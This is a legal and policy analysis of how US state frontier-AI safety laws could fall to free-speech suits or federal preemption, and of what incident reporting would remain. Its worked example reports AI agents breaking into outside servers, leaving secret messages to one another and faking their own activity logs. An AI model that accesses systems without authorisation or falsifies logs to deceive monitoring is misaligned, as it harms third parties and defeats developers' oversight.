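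California also has weaker evidence for SB 53 than it had for the Scope 1 and 2 duties, which survived with the help of studies of earlier reporting laws. Nobody can yet measure how much SB 53 reduces the risk of an event that has never happened. In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children because the state could not prove that the games caused harm. The Court has sometimes accepted a government's prediction about rare dangers, as in Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), where it upheld a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups. But that case concerned the federal government's judgment on national security, and a state would probably get less deference.

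Under the Supreme Court's decision in Moody v. NetChoice (2024), a company that challenged SB 53 as a whole would have to show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. That standard would help California defend the duties to disclose facts. It might not help with the risk assessments, because the Ninth Circuit held in NetChoice v. Bonta that the assessment duty in that case raised the same First Amendment problem in every application.

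### Why a free-speech ruling would reach further than preemption

If federal law preempted SB 53, Congress could still pass its own disclosure law. But the First Amendment limits Congress as much as it limits California, so a ruling that the state may not compel safety disclosures would also restrict federal disclosure laws. The First Amendment has already limited one such law in another field. After Congress ordered companies to report on minerals from war zones in central Africa, a federal appeals court ruled in 2014, and reaffirmed in 2015, that regulators could not make them say their products had not been found "conflict free".

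The December order's plan for an FCC reporting standard would face the same objection, because the standard would compel speech even if its main purpose were to displace stricter state rules. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bipartisan House bill, would also compel speech by having the FTC require developers to disclose information about their training data. Sokhansanj adds that xAI's theory could constrain financial, environmental and health disclosures unrelated to AI.

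The extent of the damage from a loss would depend on the court's reasoning. Under a ruling like Sanchez, legislators could require test results and incident counts instead of predictions, and much of the law could survive. If the courts adopted xAI's position, nearly any report required of an unwilling company could face strict scrutiny. Transformer quotes a spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, who thinks SpaceXAI's chance of winning is probably "pretty low" but fears losing "a whole avenue of public transparency".

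A Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind courts in New York or Illinois. The Second Circuit has applied Zauderer broadly. In 2009 it upheld New York City's rule requiring chain restaurants to post calorie counts, even though the rule was not aimed at misleading advertisements. The Seventh Circuit seems less willing to allow compelled opinions. In 2006 it struck down an Illinois law that required an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games, because deciding which games qualified was a matter of opinion. Illinois's audit requirement could raise a similar dispute if the state made companies publish an auditor's views on their safety.

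Only the Supreme Court could settle the matter for every state and for Congress, and the Oregon drug case may give it the chance. Advising the Court in that case will be awkward for the solicitor general because the administration regards some state disclosure laws as unconstitutional, but federal agencies depend on compelled reports from banks, drug companies and stock issuers. If the government asked the justices to apply strict scrutiny to all such reports, it would put federal reporting requirements at risk.

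## Could Congress do what the order cannot?

Congress could displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 with one statute, without having to prove that the three laws burden anyone. Two attempts to block state AI laws failed in 2025, and none of the five proposals that members of Congress worked on in 2026 has passed either chamber. One of the five would permanently end the states' own incident reporting, while another would leave all three laws in force and let other states go further.

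### What a statute can do

Congress can override state law through its power over interstate commerce, which by any modern definition includes training and selling a frontier model. In Gonzales v. Raich (2005), the Supreme Court held that this power reached even marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, as California allowed. A Commerce Clause lawsuit against a state law is so hard to win because it requires weighing the law's burdens against its benefits, but Congress may weigh them however it likes.

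The main limit is that Congress can regulate people and companies but cannot give orders to state legislatures. In Murphy v. NCAA (2018), the Court struck down a federal ban on states legalising sports betting because the ban was addressed to the states themselves. It contrasted this with the airline deregulation law, which forbids state rules on fares and routes, and which the Court read as giving airlines a right to operate free of them. To survive, a bill that merely barred states from regulating AI for ten years would have to be read as giving private parties a similar right. A bill that sets federal duties for AI developers and stops states from adding to them would be much easier to defend.

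### How the wording decides the result

Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. If that rule were a floor, states could demand more, and California could keep its own reporting requirement. A ceiling would prevent California from demanding even a copy of the federal report unless the statute entitled it to one.

Federal law includes both floors and ceilings. The health privacy rules are a floor because they give way to state laws that are "more stringent". The statute on medical devices is a ceiling because it bars state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court relied on that language to reject a lawsuit under New York law by a patient whose heart catheter had burst.

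A judge also has to decide which state laws the ban covers. In Morales v. Trans World Airlines (1992), several states lost their bid to police misleading fare advertisements because Congress had preempted any state rule "relating to" fares. A similarly broad phrase in an AI statute could preempt rules on hiring software and children's chatbots along with SB 53. A definition limited to catastrophic risk would affect only a few laws.

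Most preemption statutes include a savings clause, which lists the powers that states keep. In Chamber of Commerce v. Whiting (2011), such a clause let Arizona revoke the licences of businesses that knowingly hired unauthorised immigrants, even though the same statute barred most other state penalties for employers. But a savings clause does not always protect state law. Honda won the airbag case even though the car safety statute had one, because the Court still applied the ordinary rules on conflicts between state and federal law.

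Finally, Congress can set an expiry date on preemption, though it may later remove that date. In 1996 it barred states from regulating several aspects of credit reporting until 2004, then made the ban permanent in December 2003.

### The failures of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Senators turned the ban into a condition on broadband money, partly because Senate rules keep most provisions that have little to do with the budget out of such bills. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to save the measure by negotiating a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Blackburn backed out and sponsored an amendment to remove the provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99–1 on 1 July.

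Republican leaders tried again that autumn to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill, but gave up in December. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the idea "controversial" and said "both sides are kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Trump signed the December order soon afterwards.

The White House then issued the legislative recommendation the order requested. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* lists preemption as the last of the recommendation's seven priorities. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. Under the proposal,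 states would keep their general laws against fraud and for protecting consumers and children, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI.

The argument that AI development crosses state lines is a weak reason for a judge to strike down SB 53 but a reasonable one for Congress to pass a national rule. SB 53 regulates how companies develop models, which the White House does not want states to do. The problem in 2025 was that Congress would have removed state rules without replacing them. The 2026 House bills paired preemption with federal duties.

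### The five proposals of 2026

| Proposal | Incident reporting | Enforcement | Effect on SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (House draft, June) | Large developers report to a federal AI centre | Up to $1 million a day; audits twice a year for the largest developers | Displaced for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, July) | Within 72 hours to the Commerce Department; 24 hours to law enforcement if life is in danger | Up to $1 million per violation per day; federal and state attorneys general can sue; emergency orders | Core duties displaced, with no expiry date |
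| Senate draft (reported in September) | No published terms | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models | Would override state AI laws, to an unknown extent |
| Trahan revision (November) | Builds on the FRONTIER Act | Builds on the FRONTIER Act | Stronger state rules stay |
| SAFE AI Act (House outline, November) | Required | Civil penalties; emergency power over dangerous models | Both stay, and states may go further |

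The FRONTIER Act is the only proposal formally introduced as a bill with a full text, so it can be examined in the most detail. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June with four other House members.

The June draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft required large developers to send incident reports to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. The draft would have given the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies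 facing audits twice a year.

Accounts of the draft's effect on the state frontier laws conflicted. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) says that the draft would not have overridden them. A document from Trahan's office said that it would "federalize" them. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the wording could preempt all three. DLA Piper's reading is better, because a law telling developers how to assess a model before release regulates its development.

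### What the FRONTIER Act would take from the states

After seven weeks of revision by its sponsors, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the draft's broad phrase about development. Section 9 instead bars states from requiring AI developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits related to it, or report related incidents to a government body. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets.

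The three areas cover nearly everything in SB 53 that produces information, including the frontier framework, the transparency report, the incident reports and the summaries of internal-use risk. They do not obviously cover the whistleblower chapter, which protects employees and does not require the company to disclose anything to outsiders. The savings list protects general laws that do not target AI developers, and laws on children, the use of AI by businesses and individuals, and a state's own purchases.

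Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing a law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on developers, and the word "new" could cause trouble. California could argue that its act, in force since January 2026, imposes nothing new, and that Congress meant to stop only later laws. California would probably lose, because the list of targets in the sponsors' summary is strong evidence against that reading. But some judges give little weight to sponsors' documents, and deleting "new" would remove the doubt.

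A more serious defect is that the ban on state law covers more developers than the federal duties do. The FRONTIER Act requires a safety framework only from companies that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years, but the ban protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model. A frontier developer with $600 million in revenue last year and $800 million in AI spending over three years owes California a framework today. Under the FRONTIER Act it would have no such duty, and California could not impose one. The Commerce official in charge could raise the spending and revenue thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

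The same thresholds would catch some companies that SB 53's heavier duties miss, such as a laboratory that spends $2 billion on research and earns $100 million. For any large company that both laws cover, the federal duties are stricter. Companies would have to report theft of model weights or loss of control of a model even if nobody were hurt. The 72-hour deadline starts when the company has facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, whereas SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery. A report 30 days late could cost a developer up to $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

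Large developers would also need an annual independent audit of whether they follow their own framework. For the very largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, a licensed verification organisation would judge at least every six months whether the framework is good enough. California's law has no equivalent. In return, the bill would shield verification organisations from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, including suits under state law.

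States would keep a role as enforcers. A state attorney general who opts in would receive the incident reports and could sue for the federal penalties. But a suit by the US attorney general over the same violations would put the state's case on hold. A federal government friendly to a developer could therefore stall a state's case for a long time by bringing a weak one of its own.

The states might also keep more power than the sponsors intended. Section 9 does not mention minimum safety standards or emergency shutdowns, both of which Newsom's agencies have recommended for California. Read literally, the FRONTIER Act would abolish California's mild disclosure law but let the state pass a much tougher safety law. A developer would argue that a state shutdown power conflicts with section 8, which lets the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. By its terms,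 section 8 is the exclusive means for federal officials to do this, and it does not mention state officials. The developer could still win, as the airbag case shows, because a court might see a state shutdown power as an obstacle to the federal procedure.

The bill's timing could leave a gap in safety reporting. Section 9 has no start date, so the ban on state laws would apply as soon as the president signed the bill. The Commerce Department would then have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports, and companies would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. The duties to publish a transparency report with each new model and to tell law enforcement within 24 hours about an immediate danger to life have no delayed start. A one-sentence change to the bill would keep state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research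 Institute (AVERI), which works on outside auditing of AI companies, praised the bill but wants that change, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*.

A First Amendment ruling could create a lasting gap in disclosure requirements. If courts held that Congress may not compel companies to publish assessments of catastrophic risk, they would normally strike down only that duty and keep the rest of the act. The ban on state disclosure laws might then remain in force without the federal duty meant to replace them. California would argue that Congress never intended the ban to stand without the duty, and stating that in the bill would make this outcome less likely.

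### The Senate draft

Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises what four people involved in or familiar with the talks told Reuters about it. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

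No text had appeared by mid-September, so nobody could tell whether the bill would remove three frontier laws or several hundred others. The negotiators were still arguing about who would run the safety tests. A power to block releases goes far beyond anything in SB 53, so replacing state paperwork with federal control might well improve safety. But a duty of care does not by itself require developers to tell the government that a model has escaped, and a bill that preempted state incident reporting rules without replacing them would leave officials less informed than they are now.

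### Two proposals for a floor

By November, both new House proposals left room for state laws. Trahan's revision would keep state laws stronger than the federal standard. On 19 November, Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, released an outline of their Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and Maloy said it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. The sponsors are still collecting comments on the text.

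An exception for stronger laws is narrower than a true floor, because a state rule survives only if it is judged stronger than the federal one. If courts compared the rules provision by provision, California's 15-day deadline would be weaker than a federal 72-hour deadline, and New York's would be equal. Very little in current state law would count as stronger than the FRONTIER Act, so the exception would mostly protect future laws, such as those California is now considering. Under a true floor, the weaker state rules would survive too. They would add little while the federal system worked, but California would still receive its own reports if the federal government stopped enforcing its reporting rules.

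### Who wants one national rule

OpenAI wants a national standard built on what the states have done. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an annotated copy of the company's June blueprint, highlights the company's term "reverse federalism", under which Congress would codify recent and pending state laws. In the meantime, OpenAI wants other states to copy the elements that California, New York and Illinois share. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* says that "chaos at the state level" would not produce a durable approach to safety. OpenAI has some reason to support both state and federal laws, because complying with three matching state laws costs it little more than complying with one, and they give Congress a model that the company already follows.

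Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, but a draft federal bill that the company circulated to lawmakers would preempt it, along with the New York and Illinois laws. Politico published the leaked draft in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the draft would let outside evaluators certify themselves and would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before it could stop a dangerous model. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which would rule out California's proposed shutdown power. The FRONTIER Act does not clearly do this. Hashim praises the draft's provisions on company security and on handling models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the preemption wording was "not precise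 enough" and that the company would revise it.

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, makes the standard case for uniformity, saying that the bill would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The patchwork in frontier safety is small, since one framework can satisfy all three states. The better argument for a federal law is that Washington, unlike California, has intelligence agencies and classified testing, and can restrict a model everywhere at once.

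State officials object to losing the power to act first. Forty attorneys general of both parties wrote to Congress in May 2025 against the ten-year moratorium, which would have removed state protections without replacing them with federal ones. On 16 June 2026, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to take preemption out of the Great American AI Act. They argued that a freeze would stop them from acting while the technology was advancing quickly, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Colorado's attorney general has threatened to sue over preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

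The attorneys general have a weaker complaint about the FRONTIER Act, which lets them sue and replaces the state duties with stricter ones. They still distrust the federal government as the only regulator. The commerce secretary would appoint the official who writes the minimum standards and reviews the incident reports, and the Commerce Department has ignored deadlines in the president's order for nine months. A secretary who disliked the law could have the appointee write weak standards, and no state could make up for them.

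Safety groups mostly accept preemption if the federal law is strong enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that federal law should displace state frontier laws only if it sets up a strong system, and then only for the specific functions that Congress takes over. The group also wants the statute to rule out implied preemption. The FRONTIER Act meets much of the first demand but does not rule out implied preemption, which is why it is so uncertain whether a California shutdown power would survive. The Institute for Law & AI called the June draft the best federal framework yet but said that it "should not be passed" with such broad preemption. One of its researchers, Charlie Bullock, later called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction".

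The consumer group Public Knowledge also went from opposing the June draft to endorsing the July bill, according to a Trahan release on Capitol Releases. Public Citizen, another consumer group, had broader objections to the June draft. Its *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) argues that the draft would leave oversight to a federal government that has repeatedly failed to pass meaningful AI protections. The narrower July text addresses the group's concerns about consumers and children better than its distrust of federal oversight.

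### After the November elections

Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) report in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both the House and the Senate from January, and think this could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Thune will no longer decide what the Senate votes on, and Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee. Axios predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, the party's own AI framework would probably replace the Obernolte–Trahan deal as the main bill.

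That makes a pure ceiling very unlikely for the next two years, because Democratic leaders would have to schedule a vote on it. A floor, like most bills, would need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto one that left California free to go further. Overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. The bill most likely to become law in 2027 or 2028 is therefore a compromise that displaces a short list of state duties and imposes stricter federal ones. The FRONTIER Act already looks a lot like that, though Democrats now have the votes to insist on a delayed start and on Trahan's exception for stronger state laws.

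The present Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect, and any bill not enacted by then dies. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action by September beyond the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess. A bill that has advanced so little would have to be attached to legislation Congress must pass, most obviously the annual defence bill, but an attempt to do that failed in 2025.

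Republicans have reason to act before January, when they will have less say over the terms. Democrats have reason to wait, and the Senate's 60-vote rule lets them. The most likely reason for them to make a deal early is another serious incident, and even then they could pass emergency safety powers without preempting state law. The chance that Congress preempts the three frontier laws before the new members arrive is probably below one in twenty.

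## What safety reporting would remain if the state laws were displaced?

If all three state laws were displaced and nothing replaced them, the main law still requiring frontier developers to report serious incidents would be the European Union's AI Act, and those reports would go to regulators in Brussels. Federal consumer protection and securities law would still punish some false statements, but neither requires a company to tell the government that it has lost control of a model. Any other reporting would depend on what companies had promised to do.

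### What European law would still require

The AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state laws' threshold. Companies must test such models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

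Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act sets no $1 billion threshold for property harm, so it should cover many events that SB 53 leaves out.

The deadlines in days for these reports come from a code of practice that independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025, not from the Act. They run from when the company learns that its model was involved.

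| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a cyberattack | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must cover the chain of events and the causes. The state forms require much less information. California's has four brief items, and IRMI, a publisher of risk and insurance guidance, lists the same four for New York.

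Signing the code is optional, and Meta declined to sign when it was released. A signatory that misses the five-day deadline would have to explain how its report still arrived without undue delay, but it would not automatically have broken the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a model off the EU market, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

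Americans would see little of this information. The AI Office has to protect confidential material, and under the code, companies are expected to publish a summary of their safety framework only where doing so helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act lets the Commission share information with foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement. The US government could receive some of the reports if it negotiated such an agreement.

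The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that the exemption covers an accident during internal testing in San Francisco, especially if the model was never released in Europe. The Commission could answer that an agent attacking a stranger's servers is operating in real-world conditions, and that a model already on the market in Europe remains subject to the Act while its developer tests it. The second argument wouldn't apply to an unreleased model, which is often a company's most capable.

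### Consumer protection and securities law

The FTC could still sue a developer that published a safety framework and secretly ignored it, but it would have to show that the promise mattered to customers. That is easy for a promise about users' personal data but harder for one about bioweapons testing, which few people consider when they choose a chatbot.

The penalty for a first offence is usually mild. The FTC can obtain an order that binds the company for years, often twenty, but can normally seek fines only if the company breaks it. Facebook settled a case over broken privacy promises in 2011 without paying a fine, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the terms. A developer could also avoid this risk by withdrawing its framework, since the ban on deception doesn't require anyone to publish one.

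Still, an FTC investigation can extract a lot of information. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports in early October that the commission was likely to escalate a probe into OpenAI and other developers. CBS News reported later that month that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, seeking documents on safety incidents. The commission can keep what it learns confidential while it investigates.

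State consumer protection law would also survive a ruling against SB 53, as would any part of California's suit against OpenAI based on consumer protection law. But a state has to learn of an incident before it can sue over it, and reporting laws are meant to provide that information.

Rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 require publicly traded companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would care about it. The disclosure is public, which makes it more useful to outsiders than anything in SB 53's incident rules. But the SEC rules cover only incidents that jeopardise the company's own systems or data, so they may not cover an agent that escapes and damages someone else. A very large company could also decide that the losses were too small to matter to investors.

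A listed company that lies about its safety practices can be sued by the SEC and its shareholders. In 2024 the SEC fined the IT company Unisys $4 million, in part for describing cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk when it knew that hackers had already broken in. Staying silent carries less legal risk, because the Supreme Court held in Macquarie v. Moab (2024) that saying nothing is not fraud under the main anti-fraud rule unless it makes another statement misleading.

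### The White House accord and other promises

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House posted some on X. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" convene an independent board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing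 their work.

The audit promise is the most useful part of the accord because neither California nor New York requires audits, but it is much weaker than the Illinois requirement. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028 by a firm with no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days and send the redacted report to the state. The accord's published commitments don't specify who will read the audits.

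None of those commitments requires companies to report incidents, and no statute backs the Super Intelligence Force's October request for incident reports. A company that ignored the accord or the Force would face no fine. It would risk losing government business and goodwill, which may matter more under this administration than a $1 million penalty, but that depends on whether the White House notices. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the administration is considering giving the accord legal force.

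The FTC could in theory treat a broken public commitment as deception. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Force, which supervises the deal. That could make him more willing to enforce it, or more reluctant to show that it had failed.

Companies also give the federal government early access to models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024 with the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models before and after release. These are research agreements, and a company that stopped cooperating would break no law. A newer voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026, is confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to release it. The government may learn a great deal through these channels, but outsiders cannot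 check whether a company has kept its commitments.

Without the state laws, companies' safety frameworks would become voluntary again. A developer could remove its framework from its website, and one that kept the document but ignored it would risk enforcement mainly by the FTC or under general consumer law.

### A worked example

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had got into other organisations' systems without permission. Suppose it happens again, and agents under test reach the internet and break into another company's servers. Nobody is injured, and the damage comes to a few million dollars.

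Such an event would probably not meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, because only the deception clause could apply and state officials judged that the Hugging Face hack did not qualify.

The case for reporting that hack became stronger in late August. Mission Local reported that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks a lot like deceiving the developer's monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena analysed the breach in July, it was uncertain whether the agents had done that.

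The remaining obstacle is the requirement that an incident materially increase catastrophic risk. About 700 agents joined the attack, but the losses were limited. The hack probably still falls short, though a reasonable official could now decide otherwise.

The table therefore gives two answers for each legal situation. The state rows assume that all three laws are in effect, as they should be from January. The federal rows assume that the FRONTIER Act's reporting duty is in effect and its reporting system is running. That House bill covers loss of control even when nobody is hurt.

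| Legal situation | Event outside the state definition | Event inside the state definition |
|---|---|---|
| State laws in force | No incident report required | New York and Illinois within 72 hours, California within 15 days |
| State laws blocked, no federal law | No incident report required | No incident report required |
| Federal floor | Commerce Department within 72 hours | Commerce Department and New York and Illinois within 72 hours, California within 15 days |
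| Federal ceiling | Commerce Department within 72 hours | Commerce Department within 72 hours |

In the first column, blocking the state laws makes no difference to incident reporting. A federal ceiling gives the government more information than the state laws do because the federal definition is broader. A ceiling that copied SB 53's definition would lose that advantage, and one with no reporting duty would leave officials in the same position as a court order blocking the state laws.

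The state laws provide one other reporting route, the confidential summaries of internal-use risk. If the company reassessed that risk after the breakout, Cal OES could learn of it from the next summary, perhaps months later. Blocking the laws would close this route. A company that also sells the model in Europe might have to notify the AI Office within five days in any of the four situations, depending on how the argument about testing is resolved.

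Hugging Face told the public about the hack on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. Counting from 21 July, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 24 July, the European deadline on 26 July, and California's on 5 August.

A duty to report earlier would have been more useful. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. If that activity already amounted to a loss of control, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report weeks before Hugging Face noticed anything. SB 53 would not have required one, because nobody had been hurt.

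None of the four situations guarantees that the public would learn of the event. California publishes only anonymised yearly totals, and Illinois's first report is not due until 2029. Under a federal law, publication would depend on the statute's confidentiality rules and whether the Commerce Department was willing to disclose the event. People would most likely find out from the victim, as they did in July, but a victim with weaker security might never notice it. Mission Local also describes a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. The public learned that OpenAI was involved only when Reuters reported it.

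### If only part of the state laws falls

A court is more likely to remove part of a state law than all three laws at once. SB 53's severability clause preserves whatever can work without the invalid part, and it covers particular "applications" of the act as well as its provisions. A court could therefore exempt one unusual company or one kind of model and leave the rest of the law in force.

The incident reports and the basic facts in a transparency report don't depend on the risk assessments, so they would survive a First Amendment ruling against those assessments. The frontier framework is harder to separate because a single sentence of the act requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one. If a court struck out only the duty to publish, the company would still have to follow its framework, but outsiders couldn't read it. The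 attorney general would need a subpoena to find out what the company had promised.

If the court struck out the whole sentence, other duties would lose much of their purpose. With no framework, a developer would have few risk assessments to summarise in its transparency report, and the ban on false statements about complying with the framework would no longer apply to anything. California's courts ask whether the remaining text is complete and whether the Legislature would have passed it alone. The state has a good argument that incident reporting passes this test, because the Legislature gave separate reasons for it in the act's findings.

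An injunction might protect only one company. In Trump v. CASA (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to block a policy more broadly than the plaintiff needs. If SpaceXAI won an injunction against SB 53, OpenAI and Google would still have to comply. If the court's reasoning applied equally to them, they could soon win relief too, through their own suits or one brought by a trade association for its members. But a company that has publicly asked for a stricter law, as OpenAI has, would look inconsistent asking a court to block the current one.

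A company protected by an injunction would still run some risk, because the Court has not settled whether a state can later collect penalties for conduct that took place under the injunction. The justices disagreed on the question in Edgar v. MITE, a 1982 takeover case. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to keep preparing its reports without submitting them.

The loss of one state's law would matter less for public documents than for confidential ones, because a framework posted for New York can be read just as easily in California, while an incident report goes to the state that requires it. If SB 53 were displaced in 2027, New York's Department of Financial Services would still receive reports within 72 hours, but Cal OES would have to ask New York for a copy. Illinois is a weaker backup, because its framework duty does not begin until 2028. Arnold and Llerena also criticise limits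 on sharing internal-use assessments, which they call "considerably less useful if locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

SB 53's whistleblower protections are in a separate chapter of the Labor Code, so they could outlast the rest of the act but cover less. If a court struck down only the transparency rules, a covered employee could still be protected for reporting a danger from catastrophic risk. But an employee who revealed that the company had abandoned its safety framework might lose protection, because abandoning it might no longer be a violation.

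If the whole chapter were displaced, employees would fall back on California's general whistleblower statute, which mainly protects people who report breaches of law. An engineer who thought a lawful test was reckless would have much less protection. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, but that is a different complaint from a safety concern. Employees would also lose SB 53's protection against contracts that silence them. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to cancel the vested equity of departing staff who criticised the company, and it dropped the clause only after Vox reported it.

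### Would companies keep reporting anyway?

It is plausible that the major developers would keep reporting without the state laws. They published safety frameworks before any state required them. They sell nationally, and most also sell in Europe, where they have to do much of the same work. A company that has built a system for complying with the state laws saves little by dismantling it. If even one of the laws survived, most developers would probably go on publishing roughly what they publish now.

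Companies also disclosed several of this year's incidents without a clear legal duty to do so. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the Hugging Face hack. According to Fortune, OpenAI also announced that its forthcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks and that the company had paused some internal work on the model until security improved. In November 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic revealed that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model for hacking, in a campaign Anthropic had detected about two months earlier.

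Google, OpenAI and xAI have kept publishing safety reports, but they have published some late or decided that a model didn't need one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI took more than a month to publish a system card for Grok 4.

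Companies have a worse record of disclosing bad news. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details about the company's technology. Executives told staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer information. OpenAI limited the outside investigation of the Hugging Face hack to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers agreed not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Mills (2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Most of those incidents are probably minor, but the companies decide which ones the public hears about.

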